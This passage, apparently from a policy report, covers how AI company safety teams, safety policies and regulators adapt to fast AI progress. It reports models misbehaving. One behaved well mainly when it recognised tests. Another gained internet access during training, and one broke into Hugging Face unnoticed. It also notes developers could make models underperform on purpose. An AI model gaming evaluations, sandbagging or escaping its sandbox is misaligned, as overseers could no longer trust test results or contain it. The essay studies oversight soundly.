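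An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

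The Next Web points out that neither side disputes the main change, which gave senior staff within existing teams responsibility for risks such as biology and cyber. They disagree about whether the result is still a team. A unit inside a company has no legal identity of its own, so the answer depends on its staff. OpenAI reformed the team if most of them still work together under Jain, but terminated it and kept its function if they are scattered. The public reports don't show where most of them went. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

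The three teams with known dates lasted about 60 months in total. That is 0.6 endings per team-year if all three ended, or about 0.4 if Preparedness survives. Either rate is at least nine times the 0.039 per agency-year that Lewis found among US agencies. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, though, since these teams are on the list largely because reporters wrote about their endings. Teams that continued quietly would add years without adding endings. Even so, the true rate would have to be far lower than either estimate for a safety team to be as secure as an ordinary government agency.

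### Teams that ended elsewhere, and teams that turned

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have dissolved such teams. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team, which once had about 30 people and helped product designers apply the company's principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. In both cases, part of the function continued after the team was gone.

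The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, have changed their priorities without being dissolved. Both started with the goal of reverse-engineering models more or less completely, and both have since given that goal much lower priority.

The DeepMind team explained its change of course in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that a person might be able to name. The team had judged its progress by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but the team could not say what the improvement was good for. When they tried the technique on practical problems, it helped to uncover things nobody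 had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. The team cut back its work on the technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team now ties each project to a task that could show it to be wrong using today's models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for such a task. This is a small example of the routines for changing routines that defenders of dynamic capabilities had in mind.

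An example from Anthropic influenced the DeepMind researchers. In Anthropic's standard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. When the group subtracted this pattern while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The standard tests no longer measured what they were meant to, and anyone who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the misbehaviour was gone.

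Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted over the past year towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is that there have been real cases of models misbehaving, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems, and researchers need to work out why.

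These cases are moderate evidence that an existing unit can change direction in time. Both teams changed their research aims and many of their methods, which are close to what Hannan and Freeman would call basic technology, one of an organisation's core features. But their larger purpose stayed the same, and the DeepMind researchers chose their new problems partly to suit their existing skills. They also say they don't much mind what their team is called, a freedom that a body governed by statute or one that has to reassure the public does not have.

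Both teams describe a shift that took about a year. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can handle grows about sevenfold in that time. These accounts are also biased towards success, the opposite of the bias in the OpenAI list, because teams that changed course and survived are probably more likely to write about it than teams that tried and failed, which probably no longer exist.

### Inside model development or outside it?

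OpenAI presents its reorganisations as moving safety closer to research and model development. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title would be VP of Research and Safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). After the change to Preparedness, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

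The argument is reasonable. People who build a model usually learn of a problem before a separate department does, and they can fix it without negotiating. A central team can also end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. The Next Web is otherwise critical of the change, but it accepts both points and adds that many security organisations have moved the same way.

Critics reply that people are badly placed to stop a product their own team is about to ship. Leike wrote when he left in 2024 that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had run the team and seen the decisions, though he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Brundage, by contrast, wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed and to work more independently. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree.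 His departure supports the case for researchers outside the company at least as much as the case for a separate team within it.

Several others have left since, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. That should be given some weight, but executives with no safety role were leaving in the same months, so the departures alone are weak evidence about where in the company safety staff should work.

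Suppose a separate safety team notices 60% of serious problems, reports all of them, and persuades the company to act on half. The company then deals with 30% of its problems. Specialists embedded in product teams might notice 80% and, because they know the engineers, get action on 70% of those they report. If they reported everything, the company would deal with 56%. But they have to report faults in their own colleagues' product, perhaps days before its launch. On these invented figures, embedding is better if they report more than about 54% of what they notice. Brockman and Leike disagree largely about how much embedded specialists would report, which outsiders can't see.

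No safety team at OpenAI had a formal veto, so the critics' picture of a team that can say no is also wrong. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for catastrophic risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A separate team could supply the evidence and make its objections embarrassing to ignore, which is valuable but much weaker than a veto.

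OpenAI still acted on safety concerns after the reported break-up. In August it slowed the development of Astra, its next model, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. In September it cancelled the release of a new model, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported, so somebody could still stop a launch. The Next Web observes that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. That decision also came just after an embarrassing breach, when a second breach would have done OpenAI more harm than a delay. It will be harder for the company to act on a warning about a valuable model when there has been no recent incident.

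The reorganisations cause problems whichever side is right about where the teams should end up. In July 2026 OpenAI was investigating a breach, replacing its head of safety systems, moving the safety teams under a new vice-president and, according to the Financial Times, dividing up Preparedness. Scandinaro had been in his job for about five months. Hannan and colleagues would expect a company in that state to miss things. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did. The Financial Times does report that repeated reshuffles have frustrated staff, which is consistent with what Wynen and colleagues found in Flanders.

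### Changing the rules instead of the team

A company can also adapt by rewriting the policy that its safety staff apply. Most leading developers have such a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and a plan for revising the policy itself. The table gives the main versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and of OpenAI's policy.

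| Date | Version | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Safety levels that rise with capability, and a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | First version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Clearer capability thresholds and internal procedures | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A further threshold for weapons of mass destruction | Nothing major |
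| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Nothing major | Security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap | The promise to pause even if competitors did not |
| December 2023 | OpenAI 1 | Risk scores that limited release and further development | First version |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Separate reports on whether safeguards were adequate | Persuasion as a tracked risk, and some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
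| May 2026 | OpenAI's legal framework | Duties under Californian and EU rules | Nothing stated |
| August–November 2026 | OpenAI's changes after the breach | Compulsory monitoring, and a safety review before each new stage of use | Depends on the rewritten framework |

Anthropic revised its policy four times in 29 months, or about once every seven months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about threefold in that time. OpenAI took 16 months to produce the second version of its policy and another 16 to announce a rewrite, and task length grows about 13-fold in 16 months. Both companies revised their rules much faster than the European standards bodies produced their first AI standard.

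Even a policy that is revised often can fall behind the technology. OpenAI (2025) called its framework "a living document". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said in August 2026 that the framework, most of which still dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. By then task length had grown roughly 170-fold since the first version.

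OpenAI's response to the breach shows how quickly a company can move once it notices a problem. It began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July 2026, and by 7 August it was monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new arrangements on 18 November, 136 days after the incident response began. METR's doubling time is 131 days, so OpenAI narrowly missed the standard suggested earlier of no more than one doubling per update cycle.

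Under the new arrangements, a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models whenever they are used internally with tools. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

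A second incident tested some of this before the document came out. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added safeguards. This 11-day update cycle is much shorter than that of any public body described so far.

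But only the later stages of the cycle were fast. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Next Web reports the behaviour had gone on for months before anyone caught it. If so, the whole cycle took longer than 136 days, and most of the extra time was spent on noticing the behaviour, the stage where a company safety team is supposed to have its greatest advantage.

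Some of the new rules are also still only plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced trial-and-error training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards this.

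### Learning, or dropping inconvenient limits?

A company may revise a safety rule because experience has shown it to be wrong or because it has become burdensome, and the new text and the explanation can be the same in both cases. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed what one of its security levels required against skilled insiders with privileged access. Defending against such insiders is very hard, and a standard that nobody can meet is a bad standard. But Anthropic made the change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Although the explanation may be honest, the timing is what one would expect if Anthropic had changed the rule because it was burdensome.

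The 2026 version is a larger retreat. Anthropic argued that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in September 2023, when it made the promise. Since then, the situation had changed mainly in that competition was fiercer and keeping the promise was more likely to require a sacrifice. The new version's public risk reports are an improvement because outsiders can criticise them, but they do not bind the company as the old promise was meant to.

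OpenAI's 2026 changes look more like learning. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to Constantin. OpenAI still made it compulsory for trial-and-error training of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which a company seeking the easiest option would not have done. Superalignment reportedly never got the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it was promised, though that share was of a different total.

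OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, and the rewrite is unfinished. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", and that it needed stronger safeguards. So the company was replacing its rules when the strictest of them first applied. To its credit, it applied the old rating before it had the new rules, and did not redefine the level to keep Astra below it. The important question now is whether the rewritten framework will be stricter or more lenient with the next such model.

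A company may revise its safety rules because it has learned something or because the change is convenient. The most direct way to help distinguish the two is to apply the old rules to the new models. With each revision, the company could publish a list of the current and planned models that the previous version would have delayed. An empty list would suggest that the revision was routine. If the list included the company's next flagship model, the company would need a very good explanation for the change.

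The timing of changes also helps show whether a company is learning, particularly over many revisions. A company that is learning should loosen some limits long before they restrict its plans, and tighten others even when doing so hurts its business. If nearly every relaxation comes in the weeks before a launch, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. It would help if companies stated in their policies what findings would justify relaxing a limit, because they couldn't then invent the reason afterwards.

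The Safety Advisory Group's record would be even more informative. OpenAI could publish how often the group recommended delay or stronger safeguards, and how often leadership overruled it, without revealing anything about the models. Two companies with identical policies might differ greatly in these figures. In November, OpenAI invited four outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), which may produce some evidence that does not depend on OpenAI's own account.

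OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in the April 2025 version of its own safety framework, but outside rules have partly restored that limit. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which the company published in May to meet Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice, covers "harmful manipulation" alongside loss of control and help with weapons. Harmful manipulation is not identical to persuasion, and the document keeps the legal definitions separate from those OpenAI uses for its own purposes. But while OpenAI can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, it would have to deal with a regulator if it dropped manipulation from the legal one.

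## How could oversight bodies be designed for fast change?

Companies can revise their own safety rules within months, while a statute binds them but takes years to change. Several designs try to produce rules that are binding but quick to change. None has a long record in AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from the early years of the EU's AI Act.

### A fixed mission with adjustable thresholds

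A legislature can define an oversight body's purpose and what it may demand, then let officials revise the tests and thresholds without a new law. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, this keeps the body's mission and form of authority stable and moves as much of the work as possible to the periphery.

Boyne and Meier (2009) offer some support for this in *Environmental Turbulence, Organizational Stability, and Public Service Performance*, a study of Texas school districts. Unpredictable change in a district's surroundings lowered its performance, and reorganising the district internally at the same time made the damage worse. They concluded that managers can soften outside shocks by keeping the structure stable. But turbulence for a school district mostly means different pupils or less money, while teaching stays much the same. The study therefore supports keeping an oversight body's structure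 stable, but provides little evidence about how often the body should change its tests.

The AI Act uses this design for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These capabilities bring extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by consulting national experts and adopting a "delegated act". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

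The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on an update that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it still had not committed to one by April 2026. The threshold in the law was still 10^25 in late July 2026. The delay was in deciding to start the procedure, which can take as little as three months.

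One reason may be that experts can justify moving the threshold in either direction. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, explain that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability should therefore fall, but one meant to catch only the leading models should rise, because developers keep training bigger ones. Erben and colleagues prefer to track the leading 10 to 20 models, and recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Officials cannot set a number until someone makes the political decision between these aims.

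The recommended tenfold increase would also offset only about 17 to 20 months of growth in the computing used to train notable models, which grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

The regulator's capacity also matters. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would pass 10^25 operations between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. That is more than one person per model at the bottom of the range and about 56 models per person at the top.

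### Computing after training

Even a well-chosen EU computing threshold would miss part of what makes models capable. It counts the computing that goes into a model before release, including fine-tuning, but not the computing the model uses each time it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have recently made large gains on complex problems by letting models use more computing for intermediate steps.

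In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU threshold with a revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none covers the computing done when a model is used. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try many times. The smaller model would then be at a tenth of the EU threshold.

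*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that includes both kinds of computing:

score = a × log(training computing) + b × log(computing at use)

If a and b are equal, a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much per answer. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and a regulator would also struggle to apply it, because customers can decide how much computing power to use long after the developer finishes training. Erben and colleagues leave the computing power used for answers out of thresholds for developers for a similar reason.

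Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch the smaller model along with many weak ones. It is better to use the Commission's power under the Act to designate a model for its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computing its training took. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining scores from several benchmarks, comparing the result with a reference model and updating the method every six months. Nobody can run benchmarks before a model is trained, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. But a regulator could use the amount of training computing as an early warning and benchmarks as a later check.

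The power to change rules quickly can be used to loosen them as well as tighten them. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to ease the burden on their own companies, and few voters would notice a change to the threshold's exponent. The Parliament and the Council can block a change or revoke the Commission's power, which is a safeguard if their members understand the threshold's effect. Companies also need advance notice of changes, because a training run typically takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing the expected range of future thresholds.

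### Reviews and expiry dates

Officials with the power to revise a rule might not use it, so a law can tell them when to reconsider the rule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American programmes that both revised their rules in light of new knowledge and took steps to produce that knowledge, and found few.

A fixed review date makes revision more likely but does not guarantee it. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality limits every five years. When the agency set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the studies behind them. Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the data and broadly confirmed the original findings. The agency tightened the limits in 2006 and 2012, with new evidence each time, though each revision came more than five years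 after the previous limits were set. Its limit for lead stayed the same from 1978 to 2008.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of frontier models, requires two kinds of review. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions, including its threshold of 10^26 operations, still fit the technology. Large developers must review their own safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Developers can act on their reviews immediately, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature, so a definition could remain in force after the department reports that it is out of date.

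The EU reviews its AI rules more often than the institutions that enforce them. Under *Article 112* of the AI Act, as it stood in April 2026, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It has until August 2028 to report on whether the AI Office has enough powers, and until August 2029 to assess whether the EU needs a separate agency. Flaws in the office's design may therefore not come up in a scheduled review until the office has been enforcing the law for two years.

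A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators than a review date does, but it is a serious risk for an oversight body. Among the independent agencies that Boin and colleagues studied, having a sunset clause multiplied the hazard of termination by 2.7. A sunset clause on a rule can also end it when few legislators consider it obsolete. The US programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 when its legal authority expired. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

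An automatic formula would be safer than expiry for a rule such as a threshold. The EU could set its threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act contains no such formula. Erben and colleagues warn that a formula would make planning harder for companies, tempt leading developers to time their disclosures to move the threshold, and miss gains from better algorithms. Those are good reasons to let officials override the formula. If they had to publish their reasons for doing so, the threshold would stay roughly current when they took no action, whereas now it becomes outdated.

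### More than one body

If one testing body misses 30% of serious problems, three such bodies would all miss the same problem only 2.7% of the time, provided their failures were independent. The political scientist Martin Landau argued for this kind of duplication in government in 1969, borrowing the idea from engineers, who add spare components so that one failure doesn't bring down a whole system.

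Oversight bodies are rarely so independent. They may rely on the same developer for access, hire from the same few laboratories and use similar tests. If all three bodies are unable to detect the same 10% of serious problems, and each still misses 30% overall, together they miss about 11%. Nearly all of these are problems that none of them can detect, so a fourth similar body would hardly help. A body with a different source of information, such as reports from employees, could help much more.

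Each body may also become less careful because it expects the others to catch what it misses. If each of the three missed 70% of problems as a result, together they would miss 34%, more than a single diligent body would.

Washington Mutual had two federal overseers. The Office of Thrift Supervision was its main regulator, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured its deposits, could also examine it. The FDIC saw more danger than the Office of Thrift Supervision did. But the Office resisted the FDIC's requests for access and disagreed with it about the bank's rating, and an agreement between the agencies limited what the FDIC could do alone. Having a second overseer helped identify the danger but didn't lead to an effective response. In 2010 the agencies revised the agreement to give the FDIC freer access.

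The EU has many AI enforcers, but their responsibilities overlap less than one might expect. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes how the AI Office, national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor each enforce the AI Act's transparency rules and bans for different systems. If one fails, the others have no general duty to step in. The Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts is closer to a backup for general-purpose models, because it can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model that officials have overlooked.

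Events in 2026 gave some support to overlapping oversight by different countries. When the American centre stopped publishing its research, Britain's AISI went on publishing its own, so the public still had some government assessments of frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading a proposal, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body would add little protection if it only summarised AISI's tests. To run its own, it would need access to models made mostly by American companies, and the US government opposes international regulation.

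Overlapping oversight is hard to staff when skilled testers are scarce, and companies dislike answering the same questions twice. Governments could limit the duplication by having more than one body search for problems but only one enforce the rules. Ministers can learn from a disagreement over whether a model is dangerous, but contradictory orders would mostly give companies an excuse not to comply.

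### Private verifiers under a public regulator

Competition can do little to improve oversight while each country has only one AI institute. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would audit the regulators and withdraw the licences of those that fail. Replacing a poor regulator would take an administrative decision rather than an act of parliament. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

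Legal services in England and Wales have a similar structure, in which a public board oversees the separate bodies that regulate solicitors, barristers and other lawyers. This arrangement shows that a government can supervise regulators and leave the detailed rules to them. It is weaker evidence about competition between regulators, because most of these bodies grew out of established professions and lawyers seldom choose among them.

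Parts of the AI industry also want outside checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). But evaluators have much less power when a company invites them in than when the company needs their approval.

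Companies may simply choose the most lenient verifier. If leniency brings a verifier extra business worth F, and the government catches it with probability q and revokes a licence worth L, then leniency pays whenever

F > q × L

With F at £2 million and L at £10 million, the government would have to catch more than one in five lenient verifiers. This is harder in AI because there are so few customers. If four verifiers split the 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 equally, each would have three clients, and losing one could cost it a third of its income.

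An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. This is strong evidence that how verifiers are chosen and paid affects their honesty. Rechecks would be less conclusive for AI, though, because judging whether a model is dangerous is harder than measuring emissions.

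Assigning verifiers at random removes the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on. The regulator could restore some competition by repeating verifiers' tests and giving more work to those whose findings hold up. It would need enough skilled staff to repeat the tests, so private verifiers could supplement a public testing institute but not replace it.

### Preparing for a successor

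An oversight body can also plan for its own replacement by arranging to pass its test data, access to companies and staff knowledge on to its successor. If the successor had to spend six months rebuilding these, the length of tasks that AI models can handle would grow about 2.6-fold in that time at METR's rate.

Documents are the easiest part of an oversight body to preserve. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after more than two decades of advice on science and technology. The office's reports are still freely available online, but the staff who could have answered new questions dispersed. The Government Accountability Office began similar assessments in 2002 but did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019.

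A body other than the regulator could hold AI incident reports from the start. NASA has done this for aviation since 1976, collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The main reason is that pilots are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them, but the arrangement also means the records would survive a reorganisation of the regulator.

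AISI publishes the software it uses to run evaluations, so others could keep using it if AISI closed. It can't publish all its test questions, because developers might train their models on the answers, but a partner institute abroad could hold a sealed copy. Access agreements could state that a company's obligations pass to any successor the government names, though a company that shares its models voluntarily may refuse to commit to an unknown successor. Staff are the hardest to transfer. Secondments between institutes would help, because some of the people who know how the tests work would already be at another institute.

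When failed regulators were replaced in the past, successors that took over the old staff and procedures often kept the old weaknesses. A successor to an AI testing body should therefore receive its predecessor's data and access automatically but choose its own methods. It could run the old tests alongside the new ones for one cycle to keep its results comparable with its predecessor's.

### Protecting the function, not the body

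A statute, a multi-year budget and leaders whom ministers cannot dismiss make it harder for hostile politicians to punish an oversight body for unwelcome findings, but they make it equally hard to close the body if its tests no longer work.

The independent commission is the classic form of protection. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) trace the American model, which combined technical expertise with insulation from politics, to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. Congress removed much of the commission's work by deregulating railways and trucking in 1980, but did not abolish it until the end of 1995.

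Insulation may still be worthwhile despite that drawback. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office rated about 1,000 federal programmes. It gave its top grade to 49% of the 75 programmes run by independent commissions and to 17% of the rest. Part of the gap exists because commissions ran more of the kinds of programme that tended to score well. Critics also doubted that one questionnaire could measure such different work. But the ratings don't support the common complaint that insulated bodies perform badly.

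A legislature can ease the conflict by protecting the work of testing more strongly than the organisation that does it. It could require that some public body test frontier models and publish the results, give whichever body has that duty a right of access to the models, and forbid the government to close one body until another is ready. Ministers could then replace an outdated institute fairly easily, but could not leave the testing undone. They could still appoint a compliant successor, and a later legislature could repeal the law. The best protection against a compliant successor is a second body with overlapping duties, because its published results would make the successor's failures easier to see.

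### Two cycles in one body

A hypothetical national institute could combine fast and slow revision. The law would require it to test every model above a training threshold before public release. The institute could revise its tests and the number in the threshold every three months. The legislature could revise the law every two years, about as long as the AI Act lasted before its first major amendment. The three-month cycle is ambitious, because AISI needed most of 2026 to move from a weakly defended test network to a hard one.

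| Failure | Three-month technical cycle | Two-year statutory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The best models pass every test | Corrects it with harder tests | Too slow |
| The threshold's number is out of date | Corrects it | Corrects it late |
| A capable model escapes the threshold by using more computing per answer | Cannot correct it, because the law fixes what the threshold measures | Can change the measure |
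| A company uses a dangerous model internally and never releases it | Cannot correct it | Can extend the law to internal use |
| Ministers stop the institute from publishing | Cannot correct it | Can create a right to publish, if legislators want one |
| Models behave well only when they recognise a test | Corrects it once somebody notices | Little help |
| A model causes irreversible harm within weeks | Too slow | Too slow |

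A failure that appears during one cycle isn't addressed until the end of the next, so the wait is between one and two cycles, or one and a half on average. The average wait is 4.5 months for a technical failure and 36 months for a statutory one. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can handle roughly doubles in 4.5 months and grows about 330-fold in 36 months.

If 80% of failures are technical and the rest are statutory, the average wait is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 36 = 10.8 months. Statutory failures are a fifth of the total but account for two thirds of the waiting. Making the technical cycle monthly would reduce the average to 8.4 months but put great strain on the staff. Letting the institute handle half of the statutory failures itself, for example by letting it decide what the threshold measures, would reduce the average to about 7.7 months without anyone working faster.

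Delegation has limits, since few legislatures would let an institute decide whether the law covers a company's internal models, and companies would probably challenge such a decision in court. Delegation also doesn't address harm that arrives within weeks. To respond to such harm, the institute needs an emergency power already in law, like the one the Federal Aviation Administration used against Boeing in 2024. The law could, for example, let the institute suspend a model's use while it investigates.
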